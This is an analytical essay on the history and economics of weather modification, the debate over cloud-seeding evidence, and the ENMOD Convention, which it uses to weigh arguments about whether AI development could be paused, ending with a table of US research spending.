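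Cloud-seeding companies also had to convince customers that the seeding had worked. In the 1950s most customers wanted every promising cloud seeded, which left no untreated clouds for comparison. Companies instead compared rainfall with that of earlier years or a nearby area, and customers grew sceptical. By about 1956–57 the commercial business had shrunk to roughly a quarter of its peak, according to the National Research Council. That was a decade before Operation Popeye and 20 years before the treaty, so neither can have caused this first collapse.

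The incentive to prove that seeding works is still weak. Some contracts pay per seeding operation and require no independent evaluation, and operators who assess their own work may want their contracts renewed. Demand for seeding also tends to rise during droughts, when there are fewer clouds to seed, and customers often cancel programmes once the rain returns.

Liability had already driven General Electric out of field experiments, and it made the business even less attractive because the damages from one flood could far exceed the fee for a season's seeding. Research has not settled whether seeding reduces or increases precipitation downwind. Eight of the nine states where GAO found active programmes have liability requirements specific to cloud seeding.

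Many of seeding's intended uses had cheaper or more dependable substitutes. Water districts can save water, farmers can irrigate more precisely, and coastal towns can adopt stricter building codes. The 2003 committee doubted that even a reliable way to increase rainfall by 20 percent would solve the long-term problems of the driest regions.

Fog clearing is a useful test of these arguments because it works and its benefits are easy to capture. An airline can soon see whether the fog has cleared, and its own flights benefit. The number of American fog projects stayed nearly constant for decades, and Delta Air Lines paid for one at Salt Lake City. Airports already had a substitute in instrument landing systems, which guide pilots down when they cannot see the runway, so a substitute alone was not enough to end fog clearing. It also survived without federal support, which suggests that poor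 results and the difficulty of capturing the benefits held back the rest of weather modification.

The economic argument is much weaker for military use. An army that turns an enemy's road to mud gets the benefit itself, has no customers to persuade, and has little reason to fear a lawsuit. If Popeye was not worth continuing, the reason must have been its results or the political trouble it caused.

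### The seeders' reply

The Weather Modification Association, which represents people who work in the field, replied to the 2003 report within months. In *The Weather Modification Association's Response to the National Research Council's Report*, Boe, Bomar and colleagues (2004) objected above all to the word "proof", for which the committee required randomised experiments, strong statistics, extensive physical measurements and successful repetition. They argued that few claims about the atmosphere could meet this standard. The committee had accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate, although nobody can run a randomised trial on the planet. The association wanted it to judge claims about weather modification in the same way.

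They also thought the committee had ignored good evidence because its members had too little experience of seeding operations, winter storms and hail. Roland List, a physicist who had resigned from the committee in 2002, wrote that the executive summary did not give the public an accurate account of the report's contents.

Members of both sides agreed in a joint paper, *Weather Modification: Finding Common Ground* (Garstang, Bruintjes and colleagues, 2005), that there was considerable evidence that seeding changed clouds but no definitive proof. The committee's members used "proof" in the strict scientific sense, while the association meant enough evidence to justify acting. The association's standard is more sensible for a water district deciding whether to spend a small sum, because the district needs only reasonable odds of success.

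It is less convincing as a defence of the large effects that some seeders reported. The association pointed to trials in Texas in the 1980s, where seeded storm systems produced more than twice as much rain as unseeded ones and lasted 36 percent longer. The researchers estimated the rainfall by radar, but radar readings also depend on the size of the raindrops, which seeding may change, distorting the estimate. A doubling is also far larger than any increase later found in Israel-4 or the Wyoming trial, though those trials tested different clouds.

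In 1978, a year after governments signed the treaty, an advisory board to the US Commerce Department reported that a usable technology for increasing rain and snow was "scientifically possible and within sight". The board admitted that experiments had not yet given objective and repeatable results, but an official who trusted its advice would still have had a reason to continue the research. Disappointment therefore does not fully explain the cuts that followed.

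### Whether thin funding caused the weak evidence

Supporters of weather modification also object that poor evidence discouraged governments from funding research, and that without research nobody could produce better evidence. The 2003 committee largely agreed, calling this a "catch-22". According to its chairman's Senate testimony, *Critical Issues in Weather Modification* (Garstang, 2005), American research support fell from $20 million a year in the late 1970s to under $500,000 in 1999. Radar, satellites and computer models improved greatly over the same period, but researchers seldom had the money to apply them to seeding.

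The later trials support part of this objection. Geerts and Rauber consider the experiments of the 1960s to 1980s too short and too poorly equipped to settle the question. The SNOWIE experiment got clear results after the National Science Foundation paid for modern instruments and Idaho Power supplied the aircraft. With steady funding, researchers might have demonstrated the same chain of events many years earlier.

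But the evidence was weak before the funding ran out. The Defense, Interior and Commerce departments had all supported field trials generously, and the academy's panel still found no convincing proof in 1964. Larger and better trials later produced estimates that were usually smaller than those that had excited people in the 1950s and 1960s. With more funding, researchers would probably have learned sooner that seeding some winter clouds yields modest amounts of snow, but they are much less likely to have found a way to steer hurricanes.

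The catch-22 also doesn't explain why governments first cut the money. Disappointing trials could have started the decline, but so could public hostility, which would have kept researchers from running better trials. The 2003 committee's reasons for the long decline in research included growing environmental concerns and legal problems as well as exaggerated claims and the lack of demonstrable success. If the environmental and legal pressures came first, some of the evidence is missing because of opposition to weather control.

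## Two readings of the historical record for AI

Writers on AI usually mention weather control in a longer list of technologies that people planned, sometimes built, and then abandoned. Some take the list as evidence that governments could also slow or halt dangerous AI. Others think people abandoned most of these technologies because they lost little by doing so, and expect AI to be a much harder case.

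### The hopeful reading

In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas argued that people who call a halt to AI impossible have overlooked a good deal of history. He was replying to the common objection that competition makes any halt hopeless, because if one developer stopped, a less careful one would carry on. He did not claim that a halt was desirable. He has gathered some 160 candidate cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology. According to the notes for *Can we pause AI Development?*, a Philosophical Disquisitions podcast interview with him, the collection is an incomplete longlist.

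Some of his cases are delays. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Other cases are projects that governments dropped. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima never got past the design stage. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early kind of internet. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered.

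Maas thinks people underestimate how often states abandon a technology. They remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed to stop them, but mostly forget the weapons that nobody built. They also tend to assume that an abandoned project would never have worked, and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas accepts that this is sometimes the right explanation. He attributes other cases to political instability, infighting or diplomatic haggling. In a few, he thinks officials held back because they were worried about the risks, their treaty commitments or public opinion.

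His warning applies to weather control. The National Research Council reached its verdict in 2003, so we can't assume that officials in 1972 already shared it. But an explanation can be true even if people are too fond of it, and the officer who briefed the Senate in 1974 already called Popeye's results unverifiable.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, went further than Maas. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she wrote that people commonly slow technologies down on purpose, out of caution. In one of her examples, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s. The bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year.

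She also thinks economic incentives are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of a mould on bacteria in 1928. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. This delay counts against the idea that a valuable invention always arrives as soon as it can, though it is not a case of restraint, because nobody decided against developing penicillin.

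### Nuclear power and vaccine trials

A long list of abandoned projects is weak evidence unless someone gave up something valuable. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* therefore includes a case only if some actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology and held back because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. This excludes projects that nobody expected to work and those that would mainly have hurt their makers.

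Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, has studied three cases: nuclear power, human challenge trials for vaccines, and solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight). The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven other plausible cases that it has not investigated, including airships, fracking and the genetic engineering of humans.

Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) compares how four countries treated nuclear power. France turned to reactors after the 1973 oil crisis and eventually got about 70 percent of its electricity from them. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government tried to revive nuclear power, 94 percent of voters rejected the plan. Germany decided to close its plants after the Fukushima accident in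 2011.

The United States never banned nuclear power, but its Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. No reactor begun in the country in the 35 years after 1978 went into service. Heninger is unsure whether activists intended this result or whether the regulators had no reason to care about getting plants built.

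Reactors work the same way in all four countries, so the differences are good evidence that political choices mattered. It is harder to say how much each country gave up. For the United States, Heninger supposes that better regulation could make nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than electricity from coal. If reactors replaced coal for a fifth of the country's supply, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, the saving would be

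800 million × $20 = $16 billion a year.

Cleaner air would also prevent up to 20,000 deaths a year.

The financial part of this estimate depends on the comparison with coal. Heninger found only a marginal saving over natural gas, which overtook coal in American power generation between 2010 and 2022, so a company that could build a gas plant gave up little money by not building a reactor. Most of the remaining benefit was cleaner air and slower climate change, which the company could not charge customers for. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), enormous start-up costs and uncertain returns also deterred private investors from large nuclear projects. Regulation caused some of those costs, so the effects of investors' caution and political opposition are hard to separate.

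Germany is a stronger example because it closed plants that were already running. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and caused 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. The country gained about $0.2 billion a year by avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents.

The vaccine case involves larger sums and less certain estimates. In an ordinary late-stage trial, researchers give thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect a smaller group of volunteers and can get an answer in two months. Heninger, in AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023), asks why nobody used this method to speed up the first Covid-19 vaccines, even though 38,000 people in 166 countries had offered to take part.

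He points to the ethics boards that review American medical research under a 1974 law. A board faces criticism if it approves a trial later seen as unethical, but it gets little credit if a trial leads to a discovery. Researchers cannot appeal its decisions. The vaccine makers had the opposite incentive, since Pfizer or Moderna could probably have earned billions of dollars more by finishing two months sooner.

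Heninger calculates that ending the pandemic two months earlier would have saved the United States between $0.8 trillion and $1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives, though a second method gives only 20,000 lives. He assumes that researchers could have finished preparing for the trial by July 2020, but he also writes that preparation takes at least eight months. They would have had to begin in November 2019, before anyone had identified the virus, so the boards may have blocked much less than he suggests. The boards have also approved challenge trials for dozens of other diseases, and Heninger does not count the technology as fully resisted.

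### Lessons from the case studies

In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), Rick Korzekwa drew general lessons from Heninger's work. Korzekwa thinks regulation works best when people also find it shameful to break the rules. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have risked its standing among doctors and perhaps its existence, which matters more than a fine. He was also impressed that regulators could block something worth billions, which he credits partly to keeping those who judge safety separate from those who profit.

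Restrictions on using a technology can slow its improvement too, because engineers learn by building. Until about 1970, the cost of nuclear reactors fell steadily as countries built more of them. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new American plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn, and costs rose.

Korzekwa's biggest doubt is whether anyone had a strong incentive to pursue these technologies. Society would have gained from more reactors or faster vaccines, but it is unclear how much of that gain any company or agency could have kept. Rainmakers faced the same problem of appropriability. He expects AI's value to be easier to capture than nuclear power's.

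He also sees reasons why the methods that restrained nuclear power may not work as well for AI. A reactor under construction is easy to recognise, but a data centre that is training a dangerous model may look much like one that is updating a search engine. The risks of nuclear power also grow roughly with the number of plants, so a country that prevents most plants from being built avoids most of the danger. Preventing most powerful AI systems would not be enough if a single one could endanger the whole world.

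Heninger is more optimistic. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he argued that governments can stop innovation more easily than they can stop a finished technology from spreading. Most new work in an industry comes from a few cities, and when regulation crushes such a centre, another country rarely takes over. For example, countries that still build nuclear reactors use designs from before 1970. He concluded that ordinary regulation could hold back AI for decades without a global police state, though most of his historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years.

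### The sceptical reading

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, reject nearly all of this. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they end the essay by inviting engineers to join them. In their view, inventions appear soon after their prerequisites do, no matter who is working on them. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The founders argue that societies can delay a technology but cannot refuse one that gives its users quick and overwhelming advantages.

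The founders argue that nuclear power declined because it has substitutes. A country that refuses reactors loses little because it can burn coal or gas instead. Nuclear weapons have no comparable substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption by classifying it as a munition, but the effort failed within five years as the software spread over the internet. The founders accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage and that it became feasible only a generation ago.

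Much of Maas's list fits this account. A state that already had many smaller nuclear weapons had little use for Teller's giant bomb, and Maas himself says cost helped end the work on nuclear-powered aircraft. Weather control also fits, at least as a weapon, because an air force that can bomb a road loses little if it stops trying to muddy the road with rain.

Some entries may not be cases of restraint. Maas wrote that American drivers turned away from electric cars in the early 1900s because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring. One reader of the essay found this deeply implausible and thought weak batteries were a much more likely cause, since the energy batteries could store for their weight rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020. Another replied that technology and culture were hard to separate, because people saw electric cars as feminine partly because they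 had a short range and didn't need to be cranked by hand. If so, a better battery might also have changed the attitude. Under either explanation, customers bought the cars they preferred, and nobody decided to hold the technology back.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who also runs an AI company, replied to the founders of Mechanize that nothing could prove them wrong. By their reasoning, a technology that people build early must have had decisive advantages, and one that they leave alone must have had small ones. He offered renewable energy as an example of deliberate steering, because governments and investors paid for wind and solar power long before either could compete with coal.

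The objection identifies a real weakness, but the subsidies for renewable energy do not refute the founders' main claim. Governments promoted a substitute for fossil fuels, which is easier than giving up a technology that has no substitute. The sceptical view also becomes testable if a technology's value is judged by what well-informed people expected from it before the outcome was known.

### What the hopeful side concedes

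Maas named three features that seem to have helped people abandon technologies. Some technologies needed many years of work, with no certain payoff and nothing to sell along the way. Some were controlled by a single institution that could end them with one decision. Others were unpopular with the public. He found all three features missing or weaker in AI.

The lack of anything to sell during development may matter most. A nuclear-powered aircraft is useless until it flies, but an AI company can sell each model it makes on the way to a more powerful one. A commenter on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* made the same point against Heninger, arguing that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later, so officials who want strict regulation will find it harder to win support than they did for nuclear power.

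Researchers who want a worldwide halt make a similar concession. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers human extinction likely if AI development continues on its present course. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposed that governments prepare an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. They wrote that comparable cases often involved technologies with "modest short-term benefits", while AI will probably be extremely useful in business and war before progress must stop. They cited the treaties against biological weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals as partial precedents, but admitted that these were weaker than one might hope.

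A halt to AI development might also have to be stricter than past restraint. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), anyone who built an AI far more capable than people would threaten everyone, so enforcement would have to be global and might have to last for decades. Italy could give up nuclear power while France went on building reactors, but a country that gave up such an AI would gain little safety if its neighbour carried on.

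Sceptics take this as proof that rivals would never stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues instead that countries could agree to a moratorium out of self-interest, because they might lose control of what they built. This holds only if governments believe in the danger. If they do, refusing the technology is no longer a sacrifice, and past cases in which countries gave up a technology they wanted become less relevant.

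Public dislike, at least, may have grown since Maas wrote in August 2022. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing AI of this kind until it was shown to be safe and controllable. Public opinion helped stop nuclear reactors in Italy, but Italians had a binding vote on them.

### What each list leaves out

Both sides argue from collections of examples, and each way of collecting them favours one conclusion. AI Impacts starts by searching for cases that might be resisted temptations, and Maas collects delays and abandonments. Neither counts the tempting technologies that people built, so neither can show how common restraint is. Nobody knows how many tempting technologies people seriously considered over the period Maas covers. If all 160 of Maas's cases are genuine, a total of 320 would mean that people held back from half, while a total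 of 16,000 would mean that they held back from one in a hundred.

Secrecy can also lengthen the list of apparent cases of restraint. The Soviet Union signed treaties against developing biological weapons but kept developing them, so a researcher who trusted the public record would have counted this as restraint, and would have found no sign of American weather warfare in 1969. Restraint can also end after someone has recorded it. Amazon is working with X-energy to bring more than five gigawatts of small nuclear reactors into service in the United States by 2039, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

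Lists of famous weapons lead to the opposite error. Someone who starts with the atomic bomb has picked a weapon that states built, and so will find that restraint failed. People who study AI policy write about the bomb a great deal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews their work and finds that they tend to draw cautionary lessons from the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Mechanize essay's examples of simultaneous invention have the same fault. Historians know about Bell and Gray because the telephone succeeded, but two people who separately thought of something and dropped it would have left little trace.

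A fairer sample would include every technology that informed people expected to work and be valuable, whether or not its sponsors later gave it up. Neither Maas nor the founders of Mechanize count how many were given up in such a sample. One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that nobody ever gives up a valuable technology, but it can't show how likely people are to give up the next one, especially if the next one is far more valuable.

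### Where the readings part

The weather case can help settle a disagreement about whether the ENMOD Convention affected research. Recent proposals for AI would restrict development as well as harmful use. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a plan that would limit the computing power used in training, keep large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres, and restrict research that makes models more capable. The convention is a precedent for such a plan only if it held back weather research as well as military use.

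The two readings also differ on whether the amount of weather control activity depended on the law. The hopeful reading implies that programmes shrank most where limits applied, while the sceptical reading implies that their size depended on trial results, budgets and the need for water.

The largest disagreement is over whether limits hold when a technology is effective and profitable. We can't resolve it by looking at weather control, because seeding was not reliably effective or profitable. The evidence has to come from limits on effective weapons, on promising techniques that met strong opposition, and on valuable research that scientists agreed to pause. Sceptics predict that such limits will fail, so even a few that lasted would be strong evidence against their view. But if every limit that lasted applied to something weak, costly or easy to replace, the length of Maas's list would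 matter very little for AI.

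## What the ENMOD Convention forbids and what it leaves alone

A treaty can hold back research by forbidding it or by forbidding the use that would justify paying for it. The ENMOD Convention does not forbid research, but it may still have discouraged some if it ruled out military uses that armed forces wanted.

### The main articles

In Article I of the *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (1977), reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, each party promises not to make military or other hostile use of environmental modification techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" as a means of destroying, damaging or injuring another party, and not to help or encourage anyone else to do so. States that have not joined get no protection. The legal scholar Joanna Jarose writes in *A Sleeping Giant*, a 2024 study of the treaty's wording,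 that some delegations wanted the ban to protect every country, but most thought governments would then have no reason to join.

Article II defines the techniques broadly, as any method of changing the Earth or outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes", whether the change is to air, water, rock or living things. The word "deliberate" excludes side effects. A bomb that happens to start a forest fire is outside the treaty, although Jarose thinks one dropped to start the fire could fall within it.

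Article III says that the convention "shall not hinder" peaceful use. It also commits the parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of scientific and technological information about such use. A government that publishes the results of its seeding trials is therefore acting on that commitment.

Article V deals with suspected violations. At any party's request, the UN secretary-general must convene a committee of experts within a month. The experts can establish facts but may not vote on matters of substance. A party that believes another has broken the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. Silja Vöneky (2020), in *Limiting the Misuse of the Environment during Peacetime and War*, points out that China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto Council action, and calls the convention "toothless" against them.

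Article VIII required a review conference five years after the treaty took effect. A majority of parties can call another. If ten years pass without a conference, the secretary-general must ask the parties whether they want one, and ten positive replies are enough to convene it.

### How much harm is enough

The convention itself does not define "widespread", "long-lasting" or "severe". The negotiators agreed on their meanings in a separate set of Understandings:

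- Widespread means covering an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres.
- Long-lasting means continuing for months, or about a season.
- Severe means seriously or significantly disrupting or harming people's lives, natural or economic resources, or other assets.

An effect needs to meet only one of these descriptions. Jarose contrasts this with a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that also protects the environment in war. That addition applies only to damage that is at once widespread, severe and long-term, and its drafters took "long-term" to mean a decade or more.

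Lawyers disagree about the status of the Understandings. UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a page by the UN's disarmament office, describes them as an integral part of the convention, while Vöneky considers them only a record of the negotiations. The numbers in the Understandings cause few problems, because governments generally rely on them.

The same document lists examples, including earthquakes, tsunamis, and changes in ocean currents and weather patterns, among them clouds and precipitation. The negotiators agreed that causing any of these to harm another party could reasonably be expected to have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, and would therefore be prohibited. On this reading, making rain to damage an enemy is always illegal.

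Jarose cites a 1974 White House memorandum showing that the defence secretary's office insisted on the three adjectives as a minimum, apparently so that American forces could still produce fog or rain for tactical purposes. But a Dutch delegate who looked in 1976 for hostile acts that the treaty would permit found very few, and gave as examples creating or clearing fog and diverting a creek near a border.

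### Use, research and development

The prohibition in Article I applies to "use". No article forbids governments from studying, developing, testing or stockpiling the means of changing the environment.

Earlier proposals went further. The Senate's 1973 resolution would have banned research and experiments directed towards weather weapons. A Soviet draft of 1974 would have barred states from developing such techniques for military purposes or preparing to use them. The identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in 1975 left out both restrictions. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids development, gave the negotiators a recent model for a wider ban, and Vöneky shows that they borrowed much of its structure and wording.

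Vöneky nevertheless argues that the treaty covers development for hostile purposes, because she thinks the promise "not to engage in" hostile use includes the steps that lead up to it. Her reading is hard to accept, because the negotiators knew how to write a ban on development and left it out. Her reading would also make little difference to cloud seeding. She accepts that research is permitted if it has at least one plausible peaceful purpose, and water agencies, farmers and airports wanted most of the same techniques as the armed forces.

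The treaty also has no inspections, so nobody may enter another country's laboratories or airfields without its consent. A research ban would have been difficult to verify in any case, since an aircraft carrying silver iodide flares looks the same whether a water district or an air force is flying it. Hostile use should be easier to detect because it has effects outside the country responsible, but the crews of Operation Popeye logged their flights as reconnaissance for five years. Vöneky notes that the convention has no procedure for uncovering a similar programme today.

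### A civilian trial and Operation Popeye

Suppose a country seeds winter clouds over a border mountain range for three months to see if it can fill a reservoir. Its neighbour complains that 1,000 square kilometres of farmland have lost their usual snow. If the complaint is true, the effect is both widespread and long-lasting. The trial still does not break the convention, because its purpose is peaceful. The neighbour might have a claim under other international law, a question the Understandings leave open.

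The neighbour might also suspect that the reservoir is an excuse. Vöneky thinks a government cannot settle the matter just by declaring its intentions, and would find a violation if there were no plausible peaceful explanation. In this case, the reservoir is a plausible explanation. An air force could learn as much from the trial's measurements as a water agency could, and Article III encourages the country to share them.

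In *Geoengineering* (2022), Tracy Raczek, a former climate adviser to the UN secretary-general, considers this question of intent the most ambiguous part of the treaty. Iran has already accused Israel of stealing its water by cloud seeding, and such disputes may become more common as more countries try to change their weather.

Operation Popeye is a harder case. It ended before the treaty existed, but Jarose's five conditions for a violation show how lawyers might judge the same operation now. It would easily meet three of them: a party to the convention would be responsible, the change to the environment would be deliberate, and the aim would be military.

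The fourth condition concerns the size of the effect. Popeye's planners thought that continuous seeding might, in ideal conditions, produce a storm 20 miles across, or about 32 kilometres. A circle of that width covers

π × 16² ≈ 800 square kilometres,

which is enough to count as widespread. But most of the showers were far smaller, and each lasted about half an hour. If lawyers judged every shower separately, few or none would qualify. If they judged the whole campaign, which was meant to lengthen the rainy season each year, it could be both widespread and long-lasting. They could also argue that measurement is unnecessary, because changed precipitation is on the list of examples.

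The fifth condition is damage to another party. Laos and Vietnam, where nearly all the seeding took place, both joined the convention later. Landslides and washed-out river crossings would count as damage, but it is less clear whether delaying trucks on a muddy road would. Jarose also holds that the damage must actually happen, so a failed attempt is not a violation, but Vöneky disagrees.

On Jarose's reading, the air force's best defence would have been that Popeye had achieved very little. American rainmakers used the same defence when flood victims sued them. The briefing officer's description of the results as "limited and unverifiable" would have supported it. If Laos had taken its complaint to the Security Council, the United States could also have used its veto.

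### The treaty's record

The convention has 78 parties, according to *ENMOD*, a 2026 defence of the treaty by Murphy and Obregón Gieseken, lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The parties include China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not France. Only nine states have joined in the past 20 years. By comparison, Vöneky counted 183 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2020.

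The parties have held only two review conferences. The first, in 1984, reaffirmed the definition of environmental modification without clarifying it. The second took place in 1992, after Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. Iraq had signed the treaty but not ratified it, so the fires could not have violated it. The governments present agreed that military use of herbicides is illegal if it upsets the ecological balance of a region and so causes harm above the threshold. They did not agree on whether the treaty covers other simple methods, such as burning forests.

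Attempts to hold a third conference have failed. Raczek mentions one attempt in 2002. In 2013 the secretary-general again asked the parties about holding one, and fewer than ten replied in favour, according to the ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026). Raczek expected another inquiry by 2023, but there has still been no third conference. As of 2020, no one had convened the expert committee either.

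No party has ever made a formal complaint, but that is weak evidence of compliance, because a state that expects a veto has little reason to complain. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in Ukraine in 2023 affected about 7,300 square kilometres, and Jarose argues that Russia probably violated the convention if it destroyed the dam on purpose. Vöneky's narrower definition would exclude attacks on man-made structures. Ukraine still had an arguable case against another party, but it did not use the treaty's complaints procedure.

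### A ban on what nobody could do

Jarose recounts two objections by Jozef Goldblat, a Polish diplomat and one of the treaty's earliest critics. He thought no rational army would set off a tsunami or redirect an ocean current, since it could not confine the damage to the enemy. He also complained that the treaty did not ban smaller, more practical techniques. Lawyers later repeated the first objection so often that it became the standard view, and in 2019 Emily Crawford called the convention a "toothless tiger".

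A State Department memorandum of November 1973 gives this criticism some support. According to Jarose, it shows officials had accepted that changing the weather had limited military value and thought that promising to stop research on it would be no great loss. The memorandum does not show the views of the Pentagon, which had resisted any policy at all. But the Pentagon's effort went into keeping the option of modifying fog and rain for tactical use, and it had no working method of steering storms or changing climates to give up.

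Murphy and Obregón Gieseken reply that technology has caught up with what people imagined in the 1970s, and they mention biotechnology and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). They also argue that climate change has made the environment more fragile and may tempt armies to alter it. They add that investigators can now document wartime damage much better.

These are reasons for a country to join now, but they do not show that the treaty restrained anyone in 1977. The two lawyers accept that the banned techniques may have been imaginary then. Their evidence about the present is mostly warnings about what states could do, and they give no example of an army that has acquired a weather weapon. Better monitoring may also help less with rain than with other damage. A satellite can photograph a flooded valley, but an investigator would still have to show that cloud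 seeding caused the flood, and researchers have struggled to prove such effects even in their own randomised trials.

The 1992 agreement on herbicides is a better answer to Goldblat's objection. American forces had stripped large areas of Vietnamese jungle with herbicides, so the convention restricts at least one thing that armies can do.

### Whether a ban on use discourages research

A defence ministry has less reason to develop a weapon that its lawyers will not let it use. Australia's 2024 guide to the legal review of new weapons, for example, includes a check against the convention. Scientists and officers may also avoid a subject with a bad reputation. But the treaty probably discourages them less because it still allows useful military applications, such as clearing fog from an air force's own runways or cloud from above a target.

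The most direct American evidence comes from *Benign Weather Modification* (1997), a thesis by Major Barry Coble, an air force weather officer. Coble writes that Defense Department funding for weather modification research peaked at $2.8 million in 1977, the year governments signed the treaty, and ended in 1979. Harper dates the end of the unclassified budget slightly earlier. Both dates are close enough to the signing to be consistent with an indirect effect of the treaty, but Coble connects the end of the research with the bad publicity and criticism from Congress that followed Popeye's exposure. The budget was also small enough that the department did not need a strong reason to drop it. Even at its peak, it was less than the $3.6 million a year that Popeye had cost.

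Coble wanted the military to reconsider weather modification. He thought people rejected all of it because they associated it with hostile uses, and he proposed a "benign" kind that would help friendly forces or hinder the enemy without directly hurting anyone. One use he proposed was helping guided weapons hit their targets. Muddying a supply road might also qualify as benign under his definition, even though that was Popeye's main aim.

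Coble's account of the law differs from the treaty. He wrote that UN treaties prohibit using the weather to kill or maim people, and he cited a Joint Chiefs of Staff directive that forbids using it to harm people. The convention also covers damage to property and natural resources, but it prohibits only attacks whose effects exceed its threshold. The directive, as he describes it, has no threshold, so it would forbid even a small attack that injured a few soldiers. If other officers shared his understanding, the treaty and the scandal behind it may have discouraged some work that the treaty allowed.

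Other officers were less cautious. House, Near and colleagues (1996) wrote *Weather as a Force Multiplier* for a study that the air force's chief of staff had ordered, and described how American forces might "own the weather" by 2025. The paper lists five areas in which technology would have to improve, including computer models, a worldwide network of sensors and the means of intervention. Arnold Barnes of the air force's Phillips Laboratory gave a talk on the same goal in 1997. In his slides, which the website Weather Modification History quotes, he noted that the convention applies only to "widespread, long-lasting or severe" changes, and dealt separately with local and temporary ones such as extra rain.

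These officers evidently felt free to discuss weather weapons and knew the treaty's limits. But their proposals had no research programme behind them. Coble reported that in the mid-1990s the air force was spending nothing on such research and made no effort to follow civilian work, although the convention banned neither the research nor the monitoring.

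## Whether programmes stopped when and where the treaty applied

One way to test the rival explanations is to examine spending records and compare countries. A decline caused by the treaty should have begun after 1977 and mainly affected military research. Public opposition is harder to test as an explanation because it began before the treaty and could have affected any agency.

### American research spending

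*The Rise and Fall of Federal Weather Modification Policy* (Changnon and Lambright, 1987) has the longest set of figures. The figures cover federal research on deliberate changes to the weather and some on accidental changes, such as the effect of cities on rainfall. They exclude the cost of operations like Popeye.

Prices rose about two and a half times between 1972 and 1984, so the original figures hide much of the decline. To convert a year's spending to 2024 dollars, multiply it by the US consumer price index for 2024, which averaged 313.7, and divide by the index for that year. In 1972 the index averaged 41.8, so that year's $18.7 million becomes

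$18.7 million × 313.7 ÷ 41.8 ≈ $140 million.

The table does the same for other years. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Total at the time | Multiplier | Total in 2024 dollars | Interior at the time | Defense at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 2.7 | 10.25 | 28 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 1968 | 11.3 | 9.01 | 102 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| 1972 | 18.7 | 7.50 | 140 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| 1973 | 18.4 | 7.07 | 130 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
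| 1974 | 13.5 | 6.36 | 86 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 1975 | 12.4 | 5.83 | 72 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 1976 | 16.3 | 5.51 | 90 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 1977 | 18.7 | 5.18 | 97 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| 1978 | 14.3 | 4.81 | 69 | 7.6 | 0.1 |
| 1979 | 16.9 | 4.32 | 73 | 9.6 | 0 |
| 1980 | 16.8 | 3.81 | 64 | 9.4 | 0 |
| 1984 | 8.1 | 3.02 | 24 | 5.4 | 0 |
| 1985 | 10.0 | 2.92 | 29 | 5.6 | 0 |

The result for 1978 is close to the $68 million that GAO gives for that year in 2024 dollars.

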